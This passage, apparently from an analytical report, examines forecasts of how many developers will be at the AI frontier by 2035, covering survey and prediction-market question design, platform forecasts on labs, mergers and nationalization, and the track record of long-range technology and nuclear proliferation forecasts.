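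Her best answer is 36 percent if the institute scores her by squared error, and 20 percent, the share she thinks most likely, if it scores her by absolute error. Both numbers differ from the 23 percent chance she believes in.

The description of the scenarios was three and a half pages long, so many panelists had probably lost track of the exact question by the end. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had answered the wrong question. The published figure therefore mixes predicted votes and probabilities in unknown proportions. After the criticism, the institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid".

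The institute had a good reason for asking about votes, because the panel's votes can be counted and the forecasts scored even though people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also replied that several pieces of evidence support each of the report's five main findings, and that the problem does not greatly affect the results. titotal accepts that a flaw in one of 18 questions does not invalidate the rest. As titotal suggests, though, the institute could have asked for both the panelist's own probability and the expected vote, in two separate questions.

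The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a later, clearer question from wave eight, which asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80 percent. This is a real probability of an event that can be verified by counting responses, although it still combines beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

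A survey about concentration would run into the same difficulty if a panel had to decide who was at the frontier, because forecasters would have to predict how broadly the panel would define "frontier" as well as what would happen in the industry. Where a published measure exists, it is a better way to resolve the question.

### Would discussion bring the camps together?

The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether long discussion can settle a deep disagreement about AI. In April and May 2023, it recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The other eleven, nine of them superforecasters, were skeptical. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video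 calls, and looked for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. This narrowed the gap by about a fifth, but many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered theirs cited the new attention to AI risk from the public and policymakers after the release of GPT-4.

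The disagreement came more from different views of how quickly the world tends to change and how far to trust long theoretical arguments than from misunderstanding, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of it. The best early test they found, an evaluation of whether AI systems can act autonomously, would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average.

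The shorter workshop on government-led AI had a similar result. The organizers report that most changes were small, and the average interval was slightly wider at the end than at the start. The participants' first forecasts also explained 90 percent of the variation in their final ones, but that figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would be 100 percent even if everyone had moved halfway toward the average.

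Discussion would therefore probably leave much of CFR's split in place. It might still reduce disagreement more than it did on AI risk, because the institute chose its 22 participants for their strong disagreement and asked them a question that reached to 2100. Part of CFR's disagreement may come from the ambiguous slider, which a facilitator could clarify in the first hour. Those who still disagreed about whether training costs would outgrow revenue, or whether copying would continue, could watch specific trends over the next few years.

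### A concentration question with a definite answer

A better question than CFR's would be: *How many actors will have their own model on December 31, 2035 that scores at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the world's best model did on December 31, 2034?*

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unit | Any company, state or other body that trained the model's parameters from scratch. Organizations with the same majority owner count once, as does a joint project. |
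| Distance from the leader | Twelve months, with a second version at three months |
| Date | End of 2035, and the same question for the ends of 2027 and 2030 |
| Judge | Epoch AI's central estimates, published within three months of the date. If the index has ended or no longer separates the leading models, three evaluators named in advance choose a replacement. |
| Answers | 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, plus probabilities for 1, 2-3, 4-6, 7-12, 13-23, and 24 or more actors |

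The unit of analysis excludes companies that adapt someone else's open-weight model but includes those that train a new model partly on a rival's outputs. Google and Anthropic would count as separate actors despite Google's minority stake in Anthropic. A separate version should count countries instead.

Comparing a developer's score with the leader's score a year earlier avoids converting points into months, a step that can change which developers count. Epoch AI's average gap between open-weight and closed models is eight points, or about seven months at the recent trend of 14 points a year, but its direct estimate of the delay is four months. Under the twelve-month rule, at least seven developers count in late 2026, which gives forecasters a starting point. The three-month version would be closer to what many people mean by a race for first place.

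The main weakness of this question is that it can miss secret models. The judge can count only models that someone outside the developer has tested, so a military project might be at the frontier without being counted. Forecasters should know this before they answer, and the organizers could ask separately for the chance that such a project exists.

Percentiles alone would not reveal some beliefs. Someone who thinks three developers and 30 developers are equally likely could put her median anywhere between them, but her probabilities for each range would show that she expects one extreme or the other. The ranges also include a single winner and separate "two to three" from "dozens", so a respondent who gives 60 percent to the first and 30 percent to the second could be distinguished from someone who is certain.

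The 2027 and 2030 outcomes would make the question useful well before 2035, because they could serve as test questions like those in Cooke's model. Two outcomes are too few to set weights, so organizers would need to add other questions about the industry, such as the open-weight delay and the size of the largest training run. By early 2031, they could then weight each person's 2035 forecast by how well that person had done so far.

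## Questions on public forecasting platforms

Forecasters have already tried to predict the number of frontier developers on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events and earn a public score. In May 2023, the users dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked forecasters for a number of labs in *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025*, whereas CFR later asked for a position on a slider. Each Metaculus forecaster spreads probability over the possible counts, and the site combines the answers.

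The combined median forecast on Metaculus for the number of labs by the end of 2025 was 5.2 in the winter of 2024-25, from 27 forecasters. It was 5.3 in June 2025 and 6 in early November, when 67 people had taken part. In the winter forecast, the chance of more than 25 labs was 0.2 percent.

### Which labs count

The definition of a frontier lab depends on training compute. Metaculus had a companion question about a joint safety statement by three frontier labs. *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events, reproduces part of that question's text. According to that text, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind qualified as frontier labs in April 2023, and Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would also qualify with about ten times as much training compute.

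The forecasts make sense only if the threshold rises with the largest training run, though that list would also fit a fixed threshold. In April 2023, GPT-4 was the only model known to have used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a threshold that four labs had passed was almost certainly lower. By mid-2025, 12 developers on Epoch AI's list had passed 10<sup>25</sup>. With a fixed threshold, the correct answer would therefore have been at least 12, about twice the median forecast.

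An unofficial count based on Epoch AI's data gives about four frontier labs for 2025 (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and probably Google) if a lab must have a training run at least a tenth the size of the largest. The count rises to at least 12 if a hundredth is enough.

The 2023 list suggests that the narrower window is correct. Meta's LLaMA model had used about a fortieth of GPT-4's estimated compute, so a hundredfold window would have put Meta on the list. The best estimate for the end of 2025 is therefore about four labs, although the data stop in mid-2025 and Metaculus's official result could differ.

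If the correct count is four, the November median was two labs too high. That is a modest miss, because the middle half of the combined distribution ran from 4.6 to 8.1, and even well-calibrated forecasters should expect half of outcomes to fall outside such a range.

The number of labs would then be the same as in April 2023, but xAI would replace Microsoft. xAI was two months old when the question opened and was on neither part of the 2023 list. Epoch AI's 12 do not include Microsoft, and they include only Meta from the four labs next in line. So a forecaster could have predicted the right number of labs but been wrong about which labs would be at the frontier.

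The range also did not narrow as the deadline approached. It was 3.2 labs wide in the winter and 3.4 two months before the end. By contrast, the forecast for the joint statement in Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) fell from 10 percent in June 2025 to 0.5 percent in November, and the answer was no. By November, forecasters knew of nearly every lab that could count by the end of the year, but they were probably still unsure how much compute each had used and how Metaculus would apply its rules.

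### Two early answers

Two related questions had the same deadline but closed much sooner. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026* (PeterWildeford, 2023) drew 43 forecasters, who gave yes an 85 percent probability. It resolved yes on September 6, 2023, four months after it opened. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) drew 136 forecasters, who gave yes an 83 percent probability. It resolved yes on May 28, 2024, a year after it opened.

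The non-democracy was probably the United Arab Emirates, where Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B on the day that question resolved. A commenter on Manifold's *By 2028, which country other than USA/China will be most important* also credits the Emirates with the first frontier model outside the United States, citing a sister question on Metaculus. A single training run was enough for the non-democracy question to resolve yes, but none of the seven developers within a year of the leader in late 2026 is Emirati.

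These two results are weak evidence of the forecasters' skill. The final forecasts would have Brier scores of 0.02 and 0.03, but answering 99 percent to every question would have scored even better. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question should expect two yeses in a row one time in four. The questions also overlap, because a Chinese frontier lab would have been enough to settle both.

Both questions resolved yes early, but not early enough to show that forecasters were biased toward expecting slower entry. If the monthly chance of a yes was constant and added up to 85 percent by the end of 2025, the chance of a yes by September 6, 2023 was 22 percent. The same reasoning gives China about an even chance by May 28, 2024. Each question also needed only one new lab, so the results can't show whether forecasters are good at predicting the total number of labs.

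Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027* (2024) had a forecast of 81 percent from 37 people and resolved yes on February 15, 2024, more than three months before the question about a Chinese lab. A lab with a frontier model would presumably be a frontier lab, so either the questions used different definitions or Metaculus was late in resolving the one about a lab.

### New labs and mergers

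Current forecasts cover several events that could change the number of frontier AI developers, but none involves betting real money. Metaculus users forecast for points, and Manifold users bet play money.

Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) counts labs that reach the lead within two years of their founding. In June 2026, 41 forecasters together gave a 50 percent chance to zero or one such lab, 33 percent to two or three, and 17 percent to four or more. Taking the middle of each range gives an average of about two new labs. The total number of leading labs may change by a different amount, since others may drop out and older companies may catch up. In November 2025, 33 forecasters had together rated two or three new labs slightly more likely than zero or one, by 45 to 41 percent.

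Manifold users seemed far more confident that the leaders would face new competition. *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028* stood at 90 percent in April 2025, with 48 traders. But the question counts as new any company outside a list of well-known American labs and Mistral, so DeepSeek counts despite having existed for years. The model must also be at least a clear second in performance. Traders asked whether DeepSeek's R1 qualified, and whether a new lab could qualify by adapting another company's open-weight model. At the end of November 2026, all three leaders of the Intelligence Index were on the excluded list, so 90 percent now looks too high unless traders use a different measure.

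The forecasting company FutureSearch tracks possible challengers individually. In August 2026, its median date for Safe Superintelligence (SSI) to reach the frontier was April 2031, the earliest among them. SSI had raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia in July. Although every challenger's median is after 2030, at least one could still arrive sooner. For example, if ten challengers each had an independent 15 percent chance of reaching the frontier by 2030, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 80 percent.

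RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* bears on how many countries will have developers working at the largest scale. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP before June 2027. In December 2025, the consensus was an 81 percent chance that an American developer would train such a model and a 55 percent chance that a foreign one would, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. The platform relies on developers' statements and Epoch AI's estimates.

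Forecasters think a merger between leading labs is unlikely. Manifold's *Will any two top AI labs merge by EOY 2027* covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, and stood at 9 percent in December 2025, when it had 12 traders. Minority stakes and hiring deals don't count unless they clearly amount to a merger, so the market leaves out many of the ties that make developers less independent.

OpenAI could also leave the race without merging. Its charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start helping it. *Merge and assist clauses on Jan 1st 2025* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) also covered Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Metaculus found that neither had such a clause. In June 2026, 29 forecasters gave an 8 percent chance that OpenAI would use its clause by 2031, according to Metaculus'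 *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026*.

### Nationalization

Forecasts of nationalization range from about 20 to 80 percent, partly because the questions count different things as nationalization. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030* separates "soft" nationalization, which usually means heavy government control without ownership, from the "hard" kind. Manifold has a version of the same question, which CoinRithm also lists as *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* requires the government to have direct managerial authority. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* accepts either government ownership or control of any major lab.

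| Event | Forecast | People | Date | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalization of any frontier company before 2030 | 75% | 2 | October 2025 | Metaculus |
| The same event | 79% | 12 | June 2026 | Manifold, listed by CoinRithm |
| Hard nationalization of any frontier company before 2030 | 40% | 2 | October 2025 | Metaculus |
| US control of OpenAI before 2030 | 21% | 88 | February 2026 | Manifold |
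| US ownership or control of a major lab before 2029 | 23% | 9 | September 2025 | Manifold |

The forecast for OpenAI has by far the most participants, but it differs by only two points from the one below it, even though a takeover of *any* major lab should be clearly more likely than a takeover of OpenAI alone. The shorter deadline explains some of this, and traders may also have read "control" differently.

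Even an accurate forecast of nationalization would be of little help in predicting the number of actors, since replacing a private lab with a state lab leaves the total unchanged.

### When few people take part

Manifold's merger market had only twelve traders, so its probability could swing widely. It fell from 47 percent in October 2025 to 9 percent two months later. By then, users had bet a total of 489 units of play money. New users start with 1,000, so one newcomer could have bet more than all the earlier traders combined.

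The Metaculus forecast on nationalization came from two people, too few to represent a crowd's opinion. The question had gained only one more forecaster by June 2026, when Metaculus listed about 1,700 people on a question about the arrival of "weakly general" AI. The site displays both results in the same format, so readers can easily give them similar weight.

Manifold describes its forecasts as very well calibrated, but that claim covers all its markets together and gives no particular reason to trust a market with a dozen traders. Similar forecasts on two sites may also add little evidence, because users of one site can copy the other. Manifold's forecast for the number of frontier labs, 5.5 in May 2025 and 6.5 in December, was close to Metaculus's, which Manifold users could see.

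Few people write these questions, either. The username will_aldred appears on the questions about the lab count, China and OpenAI's clause. *Metaculus launches Future of AI series based on research* also credits Will Aldred with adapting questions from a list by the consultancy Arb Research. With so few writers, one poor definition can affect several forecasts.

### Why so few questions reach 2035

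Forecasting platforms mostly ask which organization will lead in the near term. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) is typical. It opened ten months before its deadline and relies on one published ranking. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that the 111 AI questions the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 had horizons from six months to more than six years. Metaculus had resolved 69 of them unambiguously by June 2023.

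Long-term questions are unattractive to forecasters, who have to wait years for a score. Using real money would not solve this by itself. For example, a contract might cost 50 cents today and pay $1 in nine years if there are dozens of frontier developers. A trader who believes the true chance is 60 percent expects a profit of 20 percent over nine years, or about 2 percent a year. If a savings account pays more, she has no reason to correct the price.

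The rules also have to last. Even a simple list of companies that defines "new" in 2025 may be useless ten years later.

Some questions created by Manifold users extend to 2035, but they are weak forecasts. In February 2025, one of them put the chance that the US or UK nationalizes a frontier lab by 2035 at 45 percent. A separate market put the chance that a top US lab is nationalized by 2030 at 42 percent. The first estimate is only three points higher, although it covers five more years and a second country.

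Another Manifold market, with three traders, covered the year of the first American nationalization. Every answer from 2031 to 2035 and "later or never" stood at exactly 50 percent. These were most likely starting prices that nobody had bet on.

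## How accurate forecasts a decade ahead have been

No one can score a forecast for 2035 yet, and forecasting platforms have resolved too few questions about frontier developers to show how accurate such forecasts usually are. The best substitute is older forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Most predicted which technologies would exist by a given date, not how many organizations would have them. Researchers who checked them report hit rates from 14 to 76 percent, and much of that range comes from different definitions of a hit.

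### How old technology forecasts turned out

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts rate each prediction on a five-point scale. A prediction counted as a hit if its average rating fell within the top two grades. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45 percent were hits. The hit rate was about 80 percent for computers and communications and below about 50 percent for every other field. The experts gave some of their best ratings to the widespread use of computers in business and some of their worst to human hibernation.

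Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the predictions. If they had given each one a probability of 0.9, their Brier score would be about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 of someone who always answers 0.5. Muehlhauser thinks a milder reading, that they meant only that each innovation had a good chance, is less likely because they put innovations with roughly even odds on a separate list.

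Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied about 300 technology forecasts. They counted a predicted date as right if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38 to 39 percent of these forecasts were right when the horizon was ten years or less, and 14 percent when it was longer. Events came early about as often as they came late. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

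*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same timing rule to 435 forecasts from 16 documents, all with horizons of at least ten years. About 35 percent were hits. Technology forecasts did slightly better, at 37 percent, and economic forecasts did worst, at about 18 percent (17 of 91). The number of companies in an industry is an economic quantity, so the economic figure may be more relevant here.

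In Mullins's data, the hit rate did not fall as forecasts looked further ahead. It was 34 percent for ten-year forecasts, 33 percent for 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond that. But a ten-year forecast counts as a hit if it is off by up to three years, and a 25-year forecast if it is off by up to seven and a half, so a similar hit rate still means larger errors in years.

Ten of the 61 forecasts based on expert judgment were right, or about 16 percent, while Mullins estimates that random guesses would have been right 21 percent of the time. She concludes that every method did better than guessing, but her test could show only that a method was clearly worse, and she took the absence of such a result as evidence that the method was better. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so their poor score is weak evidence about experts in general.

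Kott and Perconti report a much higher success rate. They collected 81 predictions from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel, about what military technology would be like in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists judged how far each had come true, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65.

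Kott and Perconti scored the forecasts generously. They counted a technology as available if a system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in at least experimental use anywhere in the world, and they gave partial credit for partly correct predictions. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, excluded vague predictions, and did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed. The list included near-opposite predictions. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship and another expected no such guns on any ground or air platform, so one of the two was almost bound to be right.

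Under this rule, a weapon counts the same whether one country or every army owns it. The equivalent forecast for AI would be that *somebody* will have a certain capability by 2035. People can be good at such forecasts without being able to predict how many developers will have the capability.

Japan has run large national Delphi surveys since 1971, asking experts when hundreds of specific advances would happen. Later official checks found that about two-thirds of the first survey's predictions had come true at least partly, but fewer than a third had come true fully.

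| Forecasts | Checked by | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Albright | Average rating in the top two of five grades | About 45% |
| Technology forecasts of 11 years or more | Fye and colleagues | Date right within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| 128 technology forecasts of ten years or more | Mullins | The same | 37% |
| 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | Kott and Perconti | A working system anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |
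| Japan's survey of 1971 | Japanese officials | Came true completely | Under a third |
| The same survey | Japanese officials | Came true at least in part | About two-thirds |

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and technical expertise made little difference to accuracy. How many organizations can afford to build frontier AI is partly an effect of how the technology develops, so good forecasts of AI capabilities may not lead to good forecasts of concentration.

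### What a hit rate leaves out

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concludes that we can learn little from past forecasting exercises about how accurate long-range forecasts can be. He is skeptical of all figures for their accuracy, including those from Mullins's study, which he commissioned for Open Philanthropy. Many of his reasons also apply to forecasts of how concentrated AI development will become.

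Vague wording is the most common obstacle to checking forecasts. One 1964 forecast was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it did not define "reliable", so a person checking it today could reasonably judge it right or wrong. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is much easier to check because it can be compared with the actual figure, which was about 370. CFR's slider is similarly vague to the weather forecast, so nobody in 2036 will be able to say whether an answer of 70 was right.

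Researchers also have to leave out forecasts they cannot check. Mullins found 761 forecasts specific enough to assess but could verify only 435. If all the others were wrong, the hit rate would be 20 percent instead of 35 percent, and if all were right, it would be 63 percent. The true rate is probably closer to the middle of that range, but the forecasts she could verify may not be typical, because good records are more likely to exist for steady, well-measured quantities such as population.

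People keep repeating old predictions that look brilliant or ridiculous and forget the rest, so some selection happens before researchers start work. Muehlhauser points out that most arguments for and against long-range forecasting rely on a few such examples. Albright avoided choosing individual predictions with hindsight by checking Kahn and Wiener's complete list, but that list comes from one of the best-known books of its kind. Less famous forecasts from the same year may have been more or less accurate.

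Lenient scoring can affect measured accuracy even more than the choice of which predictions to grade. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reviewed his own predictions in 2010 and rated 86 percent of them correct. The software engineer Dan Luu puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent and says Kurzweil relies on an optimistic "rounding up" of facts. The two did not grade exactly the same list, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

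Even a reliable hit rate would be hard to interpret without knowing how confident the forecasters were and how difficult the questions were. A forecaster who is right half the time is perfectly calibrated if she gave each prediction a 50 percent chance, but badly overconfident if she gave each one 90 percent. She can also raise her hit rate by predicting only obvious things. Muehlhauser would compare forecasts with a simple baseline, such as the continuation of a trend, but most old exercises recorded no baseline. For frontier AI, a simple baseline is that the number of developers in 2035 will be the same as today. CFR's respondents all rejected that baseline if they took the labels at the ends of the scale literally and put today's number of developers at about seven, which is the count under the one-year rule.

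### How many states would have the bomb

Forecasts of how many states would have nuclear weapons are the most like CFR's, because they also count the holders of a powerful and expensive technology. At a press conference in March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975.

Six countries had nuclear weapons in 1970 and seven had them in 1975. These counts include Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and India, which described its 1974 test as peaceful. The number did not reach nine until 2006, when North Korea tested its first bomb. Kennedy's figure for 1975 was two to three times too high. His error looks larger for new nuclear states alone, since he expected 11 to 16 and there were three.

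*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed forecasts of nuclear proliferation made by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War, and found them persistently inaccurate. Most were too pessimistic, and the independent experts' forecasts were more so than the agencies'.

One reason is that forecasters assumed countries able to build a bomb would build one. Sweden had the scientists, the reactors and a serious weapons program, but gave the program up. Taiwan and South Korea stopped theirs under American pressure. Other rich countries relied on an ally's weapons. Kennedy may have been roughly right about capability, since 15 or 20 states might well have been able to build the bomb by 1975.

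Kennedy's warning was also conditional. He said there might be that many nuclear powers "unless we are successful", and he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests at the time. Several countries signed such a ban that August, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. If warnings like his helped bring about these treaties, they helped prevent the spread he predicted. It is therefore a little unfair to count his forecast as a plain miss, although nobody knows how many states would have built weapons without the treaties.

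In *Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) argues that nuclear forecasts went wrong because American experts and policymakers have long shared a view of nuclear history, which he calls the "proliferation paradigm". They tend to imagine change as a faster or more intense version of past policies and leave little room for radically new choices. If he is right, the experts' agreement was poor evidence that they were correct, because they had all started from the same assumption.

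This history is not enough to conclude that forecasts of dozens of AI developers are probably too high, because the two technologies differ in ways that could make the number of developers higher or lower.

Organizations able to build frontier AI have a much stronger reason to do so than countries able to build nuclear weapons, because they can sell access to their models, while a nuclear weapon earns no revenue. The number of organizations able to build frontier AI should therefore be a better guide to how many will build it. Knowledge also spreads faster, since rivals can download and study open-weight models, and no treaty limits who may train a frontier model.

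The moving frontier, by contrast, reduces the number of frontier AI developers whenever a company can no longer keep up. A developer that stops improving its models will drop out of the frontier within about a year, whereas a state that built a simple bomb in 1950 and never improved it would still be a nuclear power today. The number of nuclear powers falls only when a state gives up its weapons, as South Africa did around 1990.

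The difference between being able to build a frontier model and choosing to build one matters most for governments. For CFR's diffused camp to be right, many states would probably have to pay to develop frontier models, since the market is unlikely to support dozens of profitable developers. Even states that could afford this may decide to buy access from an ally instead, much as many of them once relied on an ally's nuclear weapons.

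### Experts and generalists over 25 years

The nuclear forecasts that Yusuf reviewed were mostly public warnings and official estimates. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses better data, the probabilities that people gave in 1988 and 1997 for the next five, ten and 25 years. Participants estimated the chance that each listed country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test explosion. In 1997, they also forecast changes in national borders. The researchers counted people as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant field and saw the topic as central to their profession.

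Experts beat generalists at forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes. Accuracy fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where experts had no short-run advantage. In *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism*, a reply to comments on the study, Tetlock and his co-authors call the experts' success with proliferation the surprise finding. It contradicts the common view that specialists in world politics rarely do better than well-informed generalists.

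The result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea met the definition in the 25 years after 1997. Tetlock and colleagues found that the experts' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. They also acknowledge small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule.

Beating generalists is an easier test than beating a base rate, which is how often such events usually happen. In Tetlock's earlier work on shorter horizons, experts had trouble beating simple base rates for changes of leaders, policies and economic indicators. If two of 20 candidate states eventually build weapons, a forecaster can correctly rank those two as the most likely to do so and still do worse than a base rate, because the probabilities given to each state can be too high or too low.

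| | Forecaster who ranks states correctly | Base rate for every state |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for each of the two builders | 60% | 10% |
| Probability for each of the other 18 | 35% | 10% |
| Average Brier score | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Expected number of new nuclear states | 7.5 | 2 |

The forecaster in this example gives both builders a higher probability than any other state, but she expects nearly four times too many builders. Similarly, an AI expert might know which start-ups have the best chance of reaching the frontier but give all of them too high a probability, and so expect far too many to reach it. Tetlock and colleagues list a related hypothesis, that specialists have a career interest in exaggerating the risks they study.

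Long horizons create another difficulty, because people are bad at adding up risk over time. If an event has the same probability *f* every year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^T.$$

A 1 percent annual risk compounds to 63 percent over a century. Some people mistakenly add the annual risks and get 100 percent, while others give nearly the same answer for any period. The two Manifold markets on nationalization may show the second mistake. They gave a 42 percent chance by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035, but if the annual risk were constant from early 2025, a 42 percent chance by 2030 would imply about 66 percent by 2035.

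### Makers of leading-edge chips

The number of nuclear powers grew more slowly than forecasters expected. In chipmaking, the number of companies producing the most advanced processors fell while the market grew. Around 2002, when 130-nanometer chips were the newest, more than twenty companies could make leading-edge logic chips (the kind that process data rather than store it). By late 2018, when 7-nanometer chips had arrived, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still competing to make them.

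Most of the other chipmakers left because each new generation of factories cost more than the last. Texas Instruments decided in 2007 to rely on outside manufacturers for later generations. AMD split off its factories in 2009 to form GlobalFoundries, which took over IBM's chip factories in 2015 and gave up on 7-nanometer chips in August 2018. The Chinese company SMIC made 7-nanometer chips a few years later, but by then the leaders had moved on to newer generations. Many AI developers have likewise matched an earlier frontier without reaching the current one.

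People in the chip industry foresaw the cause of its consolidation. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock and well known by the 1990s, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. This implied that fewer companies would be able to afford one. But the law didn't specify how many companies would remain or by when, so nobody can score it as a forecast of that number.

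A rough calculation suggests that even a forecaster who had known in 2002 how factory costs and chip sales would grow would have expected about three times as many companies in 2018 as there were. Rock's law implies that factories became 16 times as expensive over that period. World chip sales rose from about $140 billion to about $470 billion, or 3.3-fold, so the ratio of sales to factory cost fell by a factor of nearly five. In the textbook model of entry, the number of companies plus one grows with the square root of that ratio. If there were 24 companies in 2002, the model predicts about ten in 2018.

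The calculation is crude because world sales include memory and older kinds of chips. Still, the error is in the direction John Sutton's theory of endogenous costs would predict. Customers who needed the fastest chips moved to the manufacturers that spent the most, and those manufacturers used the revenue to spend more on the next generation.

Nuclear weapons and the chip industry are famous because the number of countries or companies with the technology stayed small, so they are not random examples. A list that also included military drones or solar panels, which many countries and companies learned to make, would look different. The two cases show that forecasters can easily overestimate how many will acquire a technology, but not how often they do.

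### Recent scores for AI forecasts

Recent forecasts about AI have usually underestimated how fast it would improve. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about risks to humanity and some nearer events. Some of the short-term questions had answers by 2025, and the institute reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress on three tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. They were even further off about whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 percent and experts at 8.6 percent, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

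Later forecasts show a similar error. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best AI system to solve 33 percent of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five of the 15 problems.

Forecasters who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted results for the end of 2025. The AI Digest recruited most of the participants through its posts on X and monthly newsletter.

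| Quantity | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

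Two rows have a second number because OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, while the survey was open. The median forecast for mathematics was almost exactly right, and the one for software repair was slightly too high. Respondents underestimated performance in cybersecurity by 20 points, partly because some thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

The largest error was in the revenue forecast. As a group, the respondents expected only about half of what the three companies actually earned, even though half of the respondents expected AI to do every human job better and more cheaply by 2030. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that threefold growth from the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

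Revenue affects concentration because it limits how many developers can recover their training costs. In the model of entry, a market 1.9 times as large as expected has room for about seven developers instead of five if training costs are unchanged. A one-year error in the revenue forecast could therefore shift the expected number of developers by about two. Even a perfect forecast of combined revenue would not show how it was divided, since the same total could come from one dominant company or three equal ones.

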